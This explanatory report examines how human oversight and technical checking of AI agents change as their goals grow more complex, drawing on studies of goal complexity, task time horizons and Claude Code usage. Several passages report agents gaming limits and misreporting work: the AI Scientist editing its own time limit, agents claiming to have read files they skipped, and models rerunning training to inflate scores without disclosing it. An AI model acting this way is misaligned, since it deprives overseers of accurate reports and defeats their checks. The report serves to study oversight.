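# Human Oversight and Technical Tools as AI Agents Take On More Complex Goals

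## What is goal complexity, and why does it bear on oversight?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and by acting through tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or a payment system. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) uses travel to show how agents differ from systems that only generate text. A text generator can write an itinerary, while an agent can also book the trip and make sure it does not clash with the traveller's other plans. The goals people give agents range from one short task to open-ended aims with many subgoals and competing objectives. The more complex the goal, the harder it is to tell whether the agent did what people wanted.

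Human oversight means that people set an agent's limits, watch it, judge what it does and step in. Technical tools are software, including other AI models, that limits, checks or explains an agent's work. People disagree about whether complex goals call for more human involvement, better tools or both.

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Raji and Bashir point out that even Singapore's government acknowledged this in its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, apparently the only formal one of its kind. The framework instead lists common features: some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through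 sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe systems by the degree to which they have four properties, rather than proposing a better definition.

### Four dimensions and six levels

In their scheme, autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. The scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.2, the principal (the person or organisation the agent works for) must stay ready to take over at any moment. At A.3, the agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.5, it works without oversight.

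Efficacy is the agent's ability to perceive and change its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it by both how much control the agent has and whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. An agent with limited control over physical objects scores E.3, as does one with intermediate control that acts through people. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle, from a single game (G.1) to everything that human minds do (G.5).

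Goal complexity is the remaining dimension, and they call it "perhaps the most complicated dimension for governance". It has six levels, and the examples below are theirs.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0, none | Pursues no goal, so is not an agent | |
| GC.1, minimal | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | A document summariser |
| GC.2, low | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo, the Go-playing program |
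| GC.3, intermediate | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4, high | Breaks a complex goal into many subgoals, some of them hard, and must balance and sequence them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; Waymo's driverless cars |
| GC.5, unbounded | Does all of this, generates its own goal structures and interprets underspecified objectives | |

The levels are rough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3, which is defined by the ability to split up complex goals, even though they note that it lacked the reasoning to do this once requests became complex enough. A bigger problem is the lack of room at the top of the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, is already at GC.4. Every agent since then has to share that level or move into GC.5, so the scale can barely reflect two years of rapid progress.

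The levels also describe what an agent is able to pursue, but an overseer has to deal with the goal it was actually given. A model capable of GC.4 work may be given mostly GC.1 tasks. For oversight, goal complexity is therefore best treated as a property of the assignment, meaning how many subgoals, choices, constraints and competing objectives it involves, and how much of it the agent must work out for itself.

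Suppose a manufacturer sets up a purchasing agent that can read contracts, search suppliers' catalogues, write to suppliers and place orders. The company might give it any of four goals:

- **Summarise one contract.** This is GC.1. A buyer can read the contract and compare.
- **Compare suppliers for a part and draft an order.** This is roughly GC.3. The agent has to find candidates, collect prices and delivery times, choose, and fill in the order.
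- **Cut purchasing costs by 10% without harming reliability.** This is GC.4. The agent must decide where to save, in what order, and how much risk of late or faulty parts each saving is worth.
- **"Improve our supply chain."** This is GC.5. The agent has to decide what would count as an improvement before it can plan one.

The same model, with the same tools, could receive all four goals in one week.

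### Ways of measuring it

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to make goal complexity measurable. None of them ranks all four purchasing goals properly.

Plan length is the number of steps that success requires or, as a stand-in, the time people need for a comparable task. It can be high because a task is repetitive rather than difficult. Summarising 1,000 contracts takes about 1,000 times as many steps as summarising one, but each summary is no harder to write. Plan length also understates the complexity of goals that depend on one hard decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give picking the right interest rate for a national economy as an example of a complex goal, though its final output is a single number.

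Another approach counts layers of subgoals. Hierarchical planning puts abstract goals at the top, narrower subgoals in the middle and executable actions at the bottom. An agent told to "cut costs by 10%" might divide the goal into renegotiating contracts, replacing suppliers and ordering in bulk, then divide each of those into particular emails and orders. But the number of layers depends on the plan, and two competent planners can divide the same goal differently. The count also leaves out connections between branches. Ordering in bulk lowers the unit price but fills the warehouse, and the storage costs may cancel out what the agent saved through the other subgoals.

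Competing objectives add complexity because the agent must trade them off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a search drone that must cover as much ground as possible, save energy and avoid hazards. The sharpness of the conflict matters more than the number of objectives. When the cheapest supplier is also the fastest, for instance, a purchasing agent doesn't have to choose between price and speed. Counting objectives also misses any that nobody thought to state. A buyer with twenty years in the job, for example, knows which small local supplier the company must not offend, but has probably never written it down.

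Constraints, as in "achieve X without letting Y happen", also count as added complexity. They usually do make the agent's task more complex, but their effect on oversight depends on the constraint. Software can enforce "spend no more than $50,000", which makes oversight easier. A constraint such as "without harming reliability" makes oversight harder, because it takes months of deliveries to see whether the agent met it.

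The most formal proposal, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put in a footnote, is to measure a goal's complexity by its description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a goal is the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. No general procedure can compute this quantity, so in practice one can only find descriptions and hope they are close to the shortest. A complex goal can also be stated briefly. "Improve our supply chain" is four words long, shorter than most instructions for summarising a contract. Adding the conditions for success fixes this in principle, because a full statement of what the company would accept as an improvement would be very long. But nobody has written that statement, and if somebody had, the goal would no longer be underspecified. Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the possible end states are, has the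 same problem because it requires a probability for each end state, and nobody can list all the end states for an open-ended goal.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also match their levels to the classes that computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. They associate both GC.3 and GC.4 with the class NP, so the comparison can't separate the two levels. It is also misleading about oversight. By definition, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any NP problem, however long the solution took to find, but the worry about agents with complex goals is that nobody can check their results quickly.

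### METR's time horizons

Plan length is the only one of these measures with a large body of data. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and estimated how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which an agent has an estimated 50% chance of success.

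In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, which had been doubling roughly every seven months. A more recent figure for the doubling time is four months, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models have also begun to exceed what the test can measure. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer. All of the growth since March 2025 is at or above GC.4 on the goal complexity scale.

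A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent runs unattended. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also does not have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition does not make a task longer under METR's definition, which counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

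The absolute numbers are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in the human times were as large as the differences between individual people. A reported horizon of ten hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

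The more serious limit for oversight is the kind of task measured. The tasks behind the earlier horizons are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR describes them as "cleaner" than real jobs. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The November update also added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. That gap is also closing, since newer models are now "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

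So the time horizon is the best current proxy for how long and involved a goal agents can manage when success is well defined. It is good evidence that an agent could handle the supplier comparison, much weaker evidence about the 10% cost cut, and almost no evidence about "improve our supply chain".

### Complexity is neither autonomy nor danger

Agents with complex goals are often autonomous and often able to do damage, so these three properties are easy to confuse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate goal complexity and autonomy separately, placing ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo in goal complexity (GC.3 against GC.2) but below it in autonomy (A.2 against A.3). People had to start each of ChatGPT's tasks and verify its answers, while AlphaGo chose its moves alone to pursue one simple goal.

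Potential harm depends mostly on what the agent can access and change. Paying one invoice is among the simplest goals (GC.1), but a purchasing agent can do serious harm by sending a million dollars to the wrong account. The same agent working on "improve our supply chain" can do little direct damage if it can only write a memo. A company that set oversight by goal complexity alone would monitor the agent writing the memo and approve the payment without review.

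Complex goals can also leave even a careful overseer unable to tell good work from bad. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that simple goals allow straightforward tests, such as comparing an agent's summaries with human ones, whereas complex goals involve long plans, adaptation to context and trade-offs between values, all of which people struggle to evaluate directly. They conclude that harder verification requires "more sophisticated technical tools and potentially more intensive human involvement in oversight". They have in mind scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings.

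The word "potentially" applies only to the people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat better tools as a requirement and more human involvement as a possibility, but they don't spell out when people would need to do more. Perhaps both must grow together, because somebody has to interpret what the tools find. If software flags fifty doubtful clauses in a contract, somebody has to decide what to do about each one. Or perhaps people need to do more only where the tools fall short, in which case good enough tools could take over work that people do now.

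Their argument can't settle this because the question is empirical. Suppose the manufacturer will tolerate a miss rate of 1%, meaning that one in a hundred harmful orders gets past its checks. If it moves the agent from comparing suppliers to cutting costs and changes nothing else, the miss rate will probably rise. The company then has to add reviewers' hours or better software, and the choice depends on how far each lowers the miss rate and whether either works without the other.

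More human involvement also limits an agent's autonomy, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become less frequent and weaker. A company that responds to complex goals by having people make more of the decisions therefore saves less labour than it intended.

### What "more intensive" could mean

The intensity of oversight depends on how often people decide, how much time and skill each decision gets, and what they can stop. One of these can increase while another decreases. A clerk may answer 200 requests a day but spend only five seconds on each, which is less than 17 minutes in total. A senior buyer who spends two hours every Friday reviewing the week's orders brings far more time and skill, but if the orders went out on Thursday, she can stop only what the suppliers have not yet shipped. People who call for "more human oversight"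 often don't specify which of the three should increase.

Oversight also depends on when a person can intervene. With approval prompts, the agent waits before each action until a person allows or refuses it, which delays even harmless actions. Under supervision, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can interrupt. This avoids most of the delay, but if the supervisor is distracted and doesn't notice a problem in time, the action goes through.

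Approval clearly suits the drafted order because a buyer has only one document to sign or reject. Cutting costs by 10% may involve several hundred emails, orders and contract changes over months, and the company has to decide which of them should require approval. If the goal is "improve our supply chain", the company can't even list the actions in advance.

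## Why is work on a complex goal harder to check?

Checking an agent's work means comparing what it did with what people wanted. This can be harder when the goal is complex, because people may not have written down what they wanted or may be unable to work out what the agent did. Even when both are clear enough, the consequences may not have happened yet.

### Underspecified goals

A buyer can check a contract summary against the contract, but a director checking whether an agent has "improved our supply chain" has nothing similar to compare the work with. Suppose the agent cuts the stock of spare parts by a third. This frees up cash but leaves the factory more exposed to a late shipment, and whether it is an improvement depends on how the company weighs one against the other, which it never stated. The director has to decide what the goal was while she judges the work. With the agent's answer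 in front of her, she may well accept it as what she meant all along.

Tests and examples help, but they usually capture only part of a goal. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a study of 25 programming tasks in which AI systems could see some examples of what their programs had to do. Systems that scored above 90 on those examples averaged 9.9 on tests they had not seen. Some had fitted their solutions to the examples. Others failed to run, and 20 of the 50 attempts scored zero, so the drop overstates how much the examples left out.

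### The goal-plan-execution gap

Even when a goal is clear, an agent has to turn it into a plan and then carry out the plan with its tools. It can misread the request and plan the wrong work, or plan the right work and cut corners in doing it. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what people ask an agent to do and what it does. They argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent also decides which procedure to follow.

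One example is the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments went over the limit in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the finished result could not have seen this.

The main evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology lab, where biologists and computer scientists were testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies near a small LED that switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' movement with the light on and off. The lab usually computes each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then averages each of these across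 the flies.

The agent produced a tidy output file with numbers inside the benchmark's tolerance, so it passed. The team discovered that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they went through the agent's steps. The agent had picked a single fly with a lot of labelled data and used it as a proxy for the whole group, in effect duplicating that fly's data. By chance, the fly's speeds were close to the group average.

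The method matters because the next group of flies may not contain such a convenient one. The shortcut also discards the differences between flies, which researchers need to tell whether the light had a consistent effect. This one case doesn't show how often agents do this, or that checking outputs is hopeless. The benchmark would probably have caught the shortcut if it had required each fly's averages or run the same code on a second group, but someone would have had to think of that check beforehand.

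The alternative is to read everything the agent did, which can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and coordinates while four others write code, run code, handle files and browse the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, and working out whether the steps made sense would take longer. A person with a list of presidents' birthplaces and a map could probably check the answer faster.

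People can't always rely on an agent's summary instead of checking the work themselves. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. The agent skipped some files in two-thirds of runs. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with these false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they covered every file.

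Serious cases are much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two results are compatible because Zhang counted only severe cases across all kinds of coding work, while Smyth and colleagues chose a task in which skipping files is easy. Even 2% is a problem for an overseer who relies on summaries. A company with 500 sessions a week would receive about ten seriously misleading reports that look much like the other 490.

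### Long chains of steps

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and errors are independent. The chance that it gets all *n* steps right is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Steps | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

To get the 100-step figure down to 10%, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

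Errors in real work are rarely independent, though. In another task at the fly lab, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs, and the plot still looks plausible. Knock-on errors like this make the first mistake far more damaging, but they don't change the 63% figure, which depends only on the chance of making a first mistake.

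If errors share a cause, such as a misread instruction, the chance of at least one error can be much lower than if they were independent. In the extreme case, 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 99% are perfect. The error rate per step is then 1%, and so is the chance that a run contains any error, however long the run is. Clustered errors are also easier to find by sampling. A reviewer who reads 10 of 100 steps has a one in ten chance of seeing a single bad step, but is certain to see one if all 100 are bad. She still has to recognise it as bad, which is hard with labels that are off by one frame.

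Agents also correct some of their own errors. If an agent finds and repairs half of its errors, the chance that a 100-step run ends with at least one uncorrected error falls from 63% to 39%. If it repairs 90% of them, the chance falls to 9.5%. This is partly why agents can now manage long tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that METR's researchers attribute longer time horizons partly to agents adapting better to their mistakes.

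But agents don't repair all mistakes equally well. A crash produces an error message, and a failed test shows where to look. If an agent misunderstands the goal, nothing crashes, and each later step can follow sensibly from the misunderstanding. So the formula is probably too pessimistic about slips in execution, and it isn't much use for errors of judgment, where one bad early decision can matter more than the next 99 steps.

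### Late results and competing values

For some goals, even a very good reviewer can't tell on the day the agent finishes whether it succeeded. Suppose the purchasing agent replaces a supplier that delivers late 2% of the time with a cheaper one that, unknown to the company, is late 4% of the time. The company would need roughly 500 deliveries, or about a year at ten a week, to have a good chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. By then the old supplier may have found other customers, and the agent will have made many more decisions assuming the first one worked.

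Waiting does not resolve a conflict between values. If the new supplier saves $200,000 a year and causes one extra day of stoppages, the finance director and the factory manager can accept both facts and still disagree about whether the agent did well. When they disagree, there is no agreed set of faulty results from which to calculate a miss rate.

Academic peer review gives some idea of how large such disagreements can be. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Reviewers have to weigh originality, rigour and importance against each other, and there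 is no agreed way to do so. Some of the disagreement probably came from haste or lack of expertise rather than from conflicting values.

### Reviewers who know less than the task demands

Expertise can make a check very easy. Ryo, the lead researcher on the fly project, knows that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate. He can plot the positions of two leg tips and see at a glance whether they move in opposite phase. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. Someone who doesn't know how flies walk couldn't tell that from the same plot.

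More complex goals require more kinds of expertise, so one reviewer is less likely to have them all. The purchasing agent's cost cuts may involve contract law, metallurgy and shipping schedules. A buyer can judge the prices and still miss that a cheaper bolt is made from the wrong steel. Having a specialist check each part of the work helps, but it can leave nobody responsible for how those parts fit together.

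### Proofs that are hard to find and cheap to check

Mathematics is a good test of whether work on complex goals is hard to check. The local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, had been open since 1991. OpenAI's models proved it on October 18, 2026, and the next day the company had a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI published both versions later that month with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

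In Lean, every step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or proven results. A small program checks each step and rejects the whole proof if one fails, so the error-chain calculation no longer applies. Even if a proof has a hundred thousand steps and the model made many mistakes while finding it, none of those mistakes can remain in a step that Lean accepts. The reviewer doesn't need to follow the proof or trust the model.

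Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Lean checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, and small details can change what that theorem means. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they have no negatives. A formula copied carelessly from a paper could be true in Lean but false as mathematicians meant it.

Checking takes substantial work when results arrive in bulk. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

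A certificate can also cover less than the paper it comes with. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also argue that there are infinitely many, so a statement that Lean checked "the result" leaves unclear which claim was checked.

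Even so, checking a theorem's statement and definitions is far easier than checking its proof, and takes no more work when the proof is longer. But this only helps when the goal is a proof. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. If the models' goal had been to help mathematicians understand waves, a Lean certificate would have confirmed only part of what they needed to achieve.

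### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues studied a goal with no such certificate. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike what it is used to. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model credits, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

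The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents could correct small mistakes, but not a bad judgment about where the research should go. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. One of them repaired rented machines that kept crashing and caught a statistical error that had briefly seemed to overturn its main finding. But both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The agent working on data tables found that a few signals from inside the model didn't work and concluded that none would, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

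These reviews took days and needed people who had already spent months on the same questions. The agents also had AI reviewers, which were much cheaper and found many of the flaws that the experts later criticised. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the stricter reviewer can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and it might reject everything.

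Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to one model. Because no agent produced a good paper, the verdicts don't show how hard it is for experts to confirm that a good paper is correct, which may be much harder than rejecting a poor one.

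The research group Epoch AI gave its agents a goal that looks easier to check because it came with a score. It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had recently developed and neither model had seen.

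On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. The figure fell to 15% once Epoch adjusted for the method's slower training and excluded gains that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models had reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Even for a useless method, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns. Both models also overstated how new their methods were.

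Epoch's researchers therefore had to check every result by hand, even though a computer had calculated the scores. Each score measured how well one run had done, but Epoch wanted to know whether the agent had invented a method that worked. Fixing the number of runs in advance would remove most of the problem with lucky scores, but judging novelty would still require someone who knows the earlier research.

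Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results in the logs of the agents they studied, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. So dishonest reporting makes open-ended research harder to check, but it isn't the main difficulty. A candid agent can still spend six days on a weak idea, and it takes an expert to see that the idea was weak.

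Agents are also likely to be weakest on much of the work that is hardest to check. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America explains that this method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Newer models have not yet closed this gap in performance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

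### A better predictor than complexity

Goal complexity is still a useful warning sign, because complex goals tend to leave more unsaid, take more steps and involve more trade-offs, all of which make checking harder. But a company that relied on complexity alone would worry too little about some simple goals and too much about some complex ones. The fruit-fly comparison was a simple goal, around GC.2 on the scale from the previous section, but wrong work passed its check. Mathematicians had failed for 35 years to find the local smoothing proof, but a computer can check it.

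Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable if evidence other than the model's own report can establish whether it succeeded, followed the rules and caused important side effects. By this standard, they note, a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that clicks through somebody's account. The best predictor of how hard a task is to check is probably how much of what people want they can test independently of the agent's report, at a price they will pay, before they have to rely on the result. The cases here are too few to prove this, but it fits them better than complexity does.

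A single goal can have some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard. If a manufacturer wants to cut costs by 10%, its accounts will show whether spending fell, but not whether reliability suffered.

The company could make the goal easier to check by replacing "without harming reliability" with "use only suppliers that delivered at least 98% of orders on time over the past two years". A clerk or a short program could check that in minutes. But past punctuality is only a proxy for future reliability, and an agent that looks for the cheapest supplier above 98% may well find one that is about to get worse.

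## How much oversight do people give, and how well do they do it?

Much of the data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which can analyse records of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. These records show what people do in ordinary work rather than what they say they do. But nearly all of them concern software, which people can test by running it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people trusting its agents.

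### More questions and interruptions on complex goals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares 500,000 Claude Code sessions by how complex their goals were. The researchers divided sessions into turns, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. On more complex goals, users interrupted more often, but the agent's requests for clarification increased faster. The agent stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest.

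Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex goals, questions occurred in 16.4% of turns and interruptions in 7.1%. If those figures are right, about three-quarters of turns had neither.

Anthropic had Claude grade the complexity of the goals. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions, though they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. We can learn little from these grades about open-ended goals. In a related analysis, Anthropic's examples of high-complexity tasks were writing a compiler and finding unknown security flaws, which are difficult but have fairly clear criteria for success.

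Many of the stops had little to do with catching mistakes. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 32% of interruptions by people, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users interrupted 7.1% of turns, but they did not find something wrong each time, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how much they missed.

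An agent can fill some of the gaps in a complex goal by asking questions when it runs into a choice the user never considered. But this works only when the agent recognises that it is uncertain, and an agent that confidently misreads an instruction has no reason to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and these data seem to point the other way. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on high-complexity tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

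The two results are compatible, partly because one is measured per turn and the other per action. People can interrupt a larger share of turns while a larger share of the agent's actions goes ahead without them. Suppose users interrupt 5% of simple turns, which contain five actions each, and 7.1% of complex turns, which contain 20 each. That works out to one interruption per 100 actions in simple turns and about one per 280 in complex turns. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more.

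### Why experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

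These trends are consistent if people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. A new user who approves every action can object before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches it, and steps in when something looks wrong.

Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some people turn on automatic approval simply because they have learned where the setting is. People who dislike delegating may give up on the product long before their 750th session, which would raise the average use of automatic approval among those who remain. The two trends are also separate averages, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the same people who interrupt.

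Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less can be a sensible response to a better agent or a sign of complacency, and the number of interventions alone is not enough to tell which.

### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Employees there often run many agents at once, and by August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

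According to Park, the researchers calculated these ratios by adding up the hours of the agents that employees ran in interactive sessions, including any subagents (extra agents that an agent starts to do part of its work), and assuming that each employee worked 40 hours a week. Ten subagents running side by side for an hour therefore count as ten hours. The ratio roughly measures how much work is going on, but not how much of it needs checking.

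Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the hours by department. The word counts below are calculated from those hours and the reading speed.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Approximate number of words |
|---|---|---|
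| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million |

An engineer who spent all 168 hours of the week reading could read about 40% of what her agents wrote. With ten hours a week, she could read just over 2%.

Nobody needs to read all of the output, because much of it is probably intermediate work and an engineer can test a program without reading every line. But deciding whether a contract clause or a piece of code is right takes longer than reading it at 250 words a minute.

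People's attention is already the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. But if a company treats the waiting as waste, its employees will be under pressure to decide faster.

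The agents are also bad at signalling what is urgent. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared their requests to someone demanding help with a juice box as urgently as someone with a bleeding finger would. A reviewer who can't tell which requests matter has to open all of them or guess.

Employees have responded in part by building tools to manage their agents. Such "meta-work" also includes planning work for agents, having one agent review another, and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the figure as 22% of employees' time, but the researchers obtained it by having a model classify 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so it is closer to a share of conversations than of hours.

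Leaving so much output unread has not visibly made the code worse. The researchers compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had submitted in the same month to the same part of the codebase. Park reports no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reversed the two kinds of code. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because engineers usually reverse bad code after somebody notices a problem, and people who read less have fewer chances to notice.

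Anthropic has not released the raw data. The company also tripled in size within a year, which makes it harder to tell which changes the agents caused. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of a possible stock market listing. Few other companies use agents this heavily, so the ratios are better evidence of what could happen at other companies than of what is happening there now.

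### Plans get more scrutiny than permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

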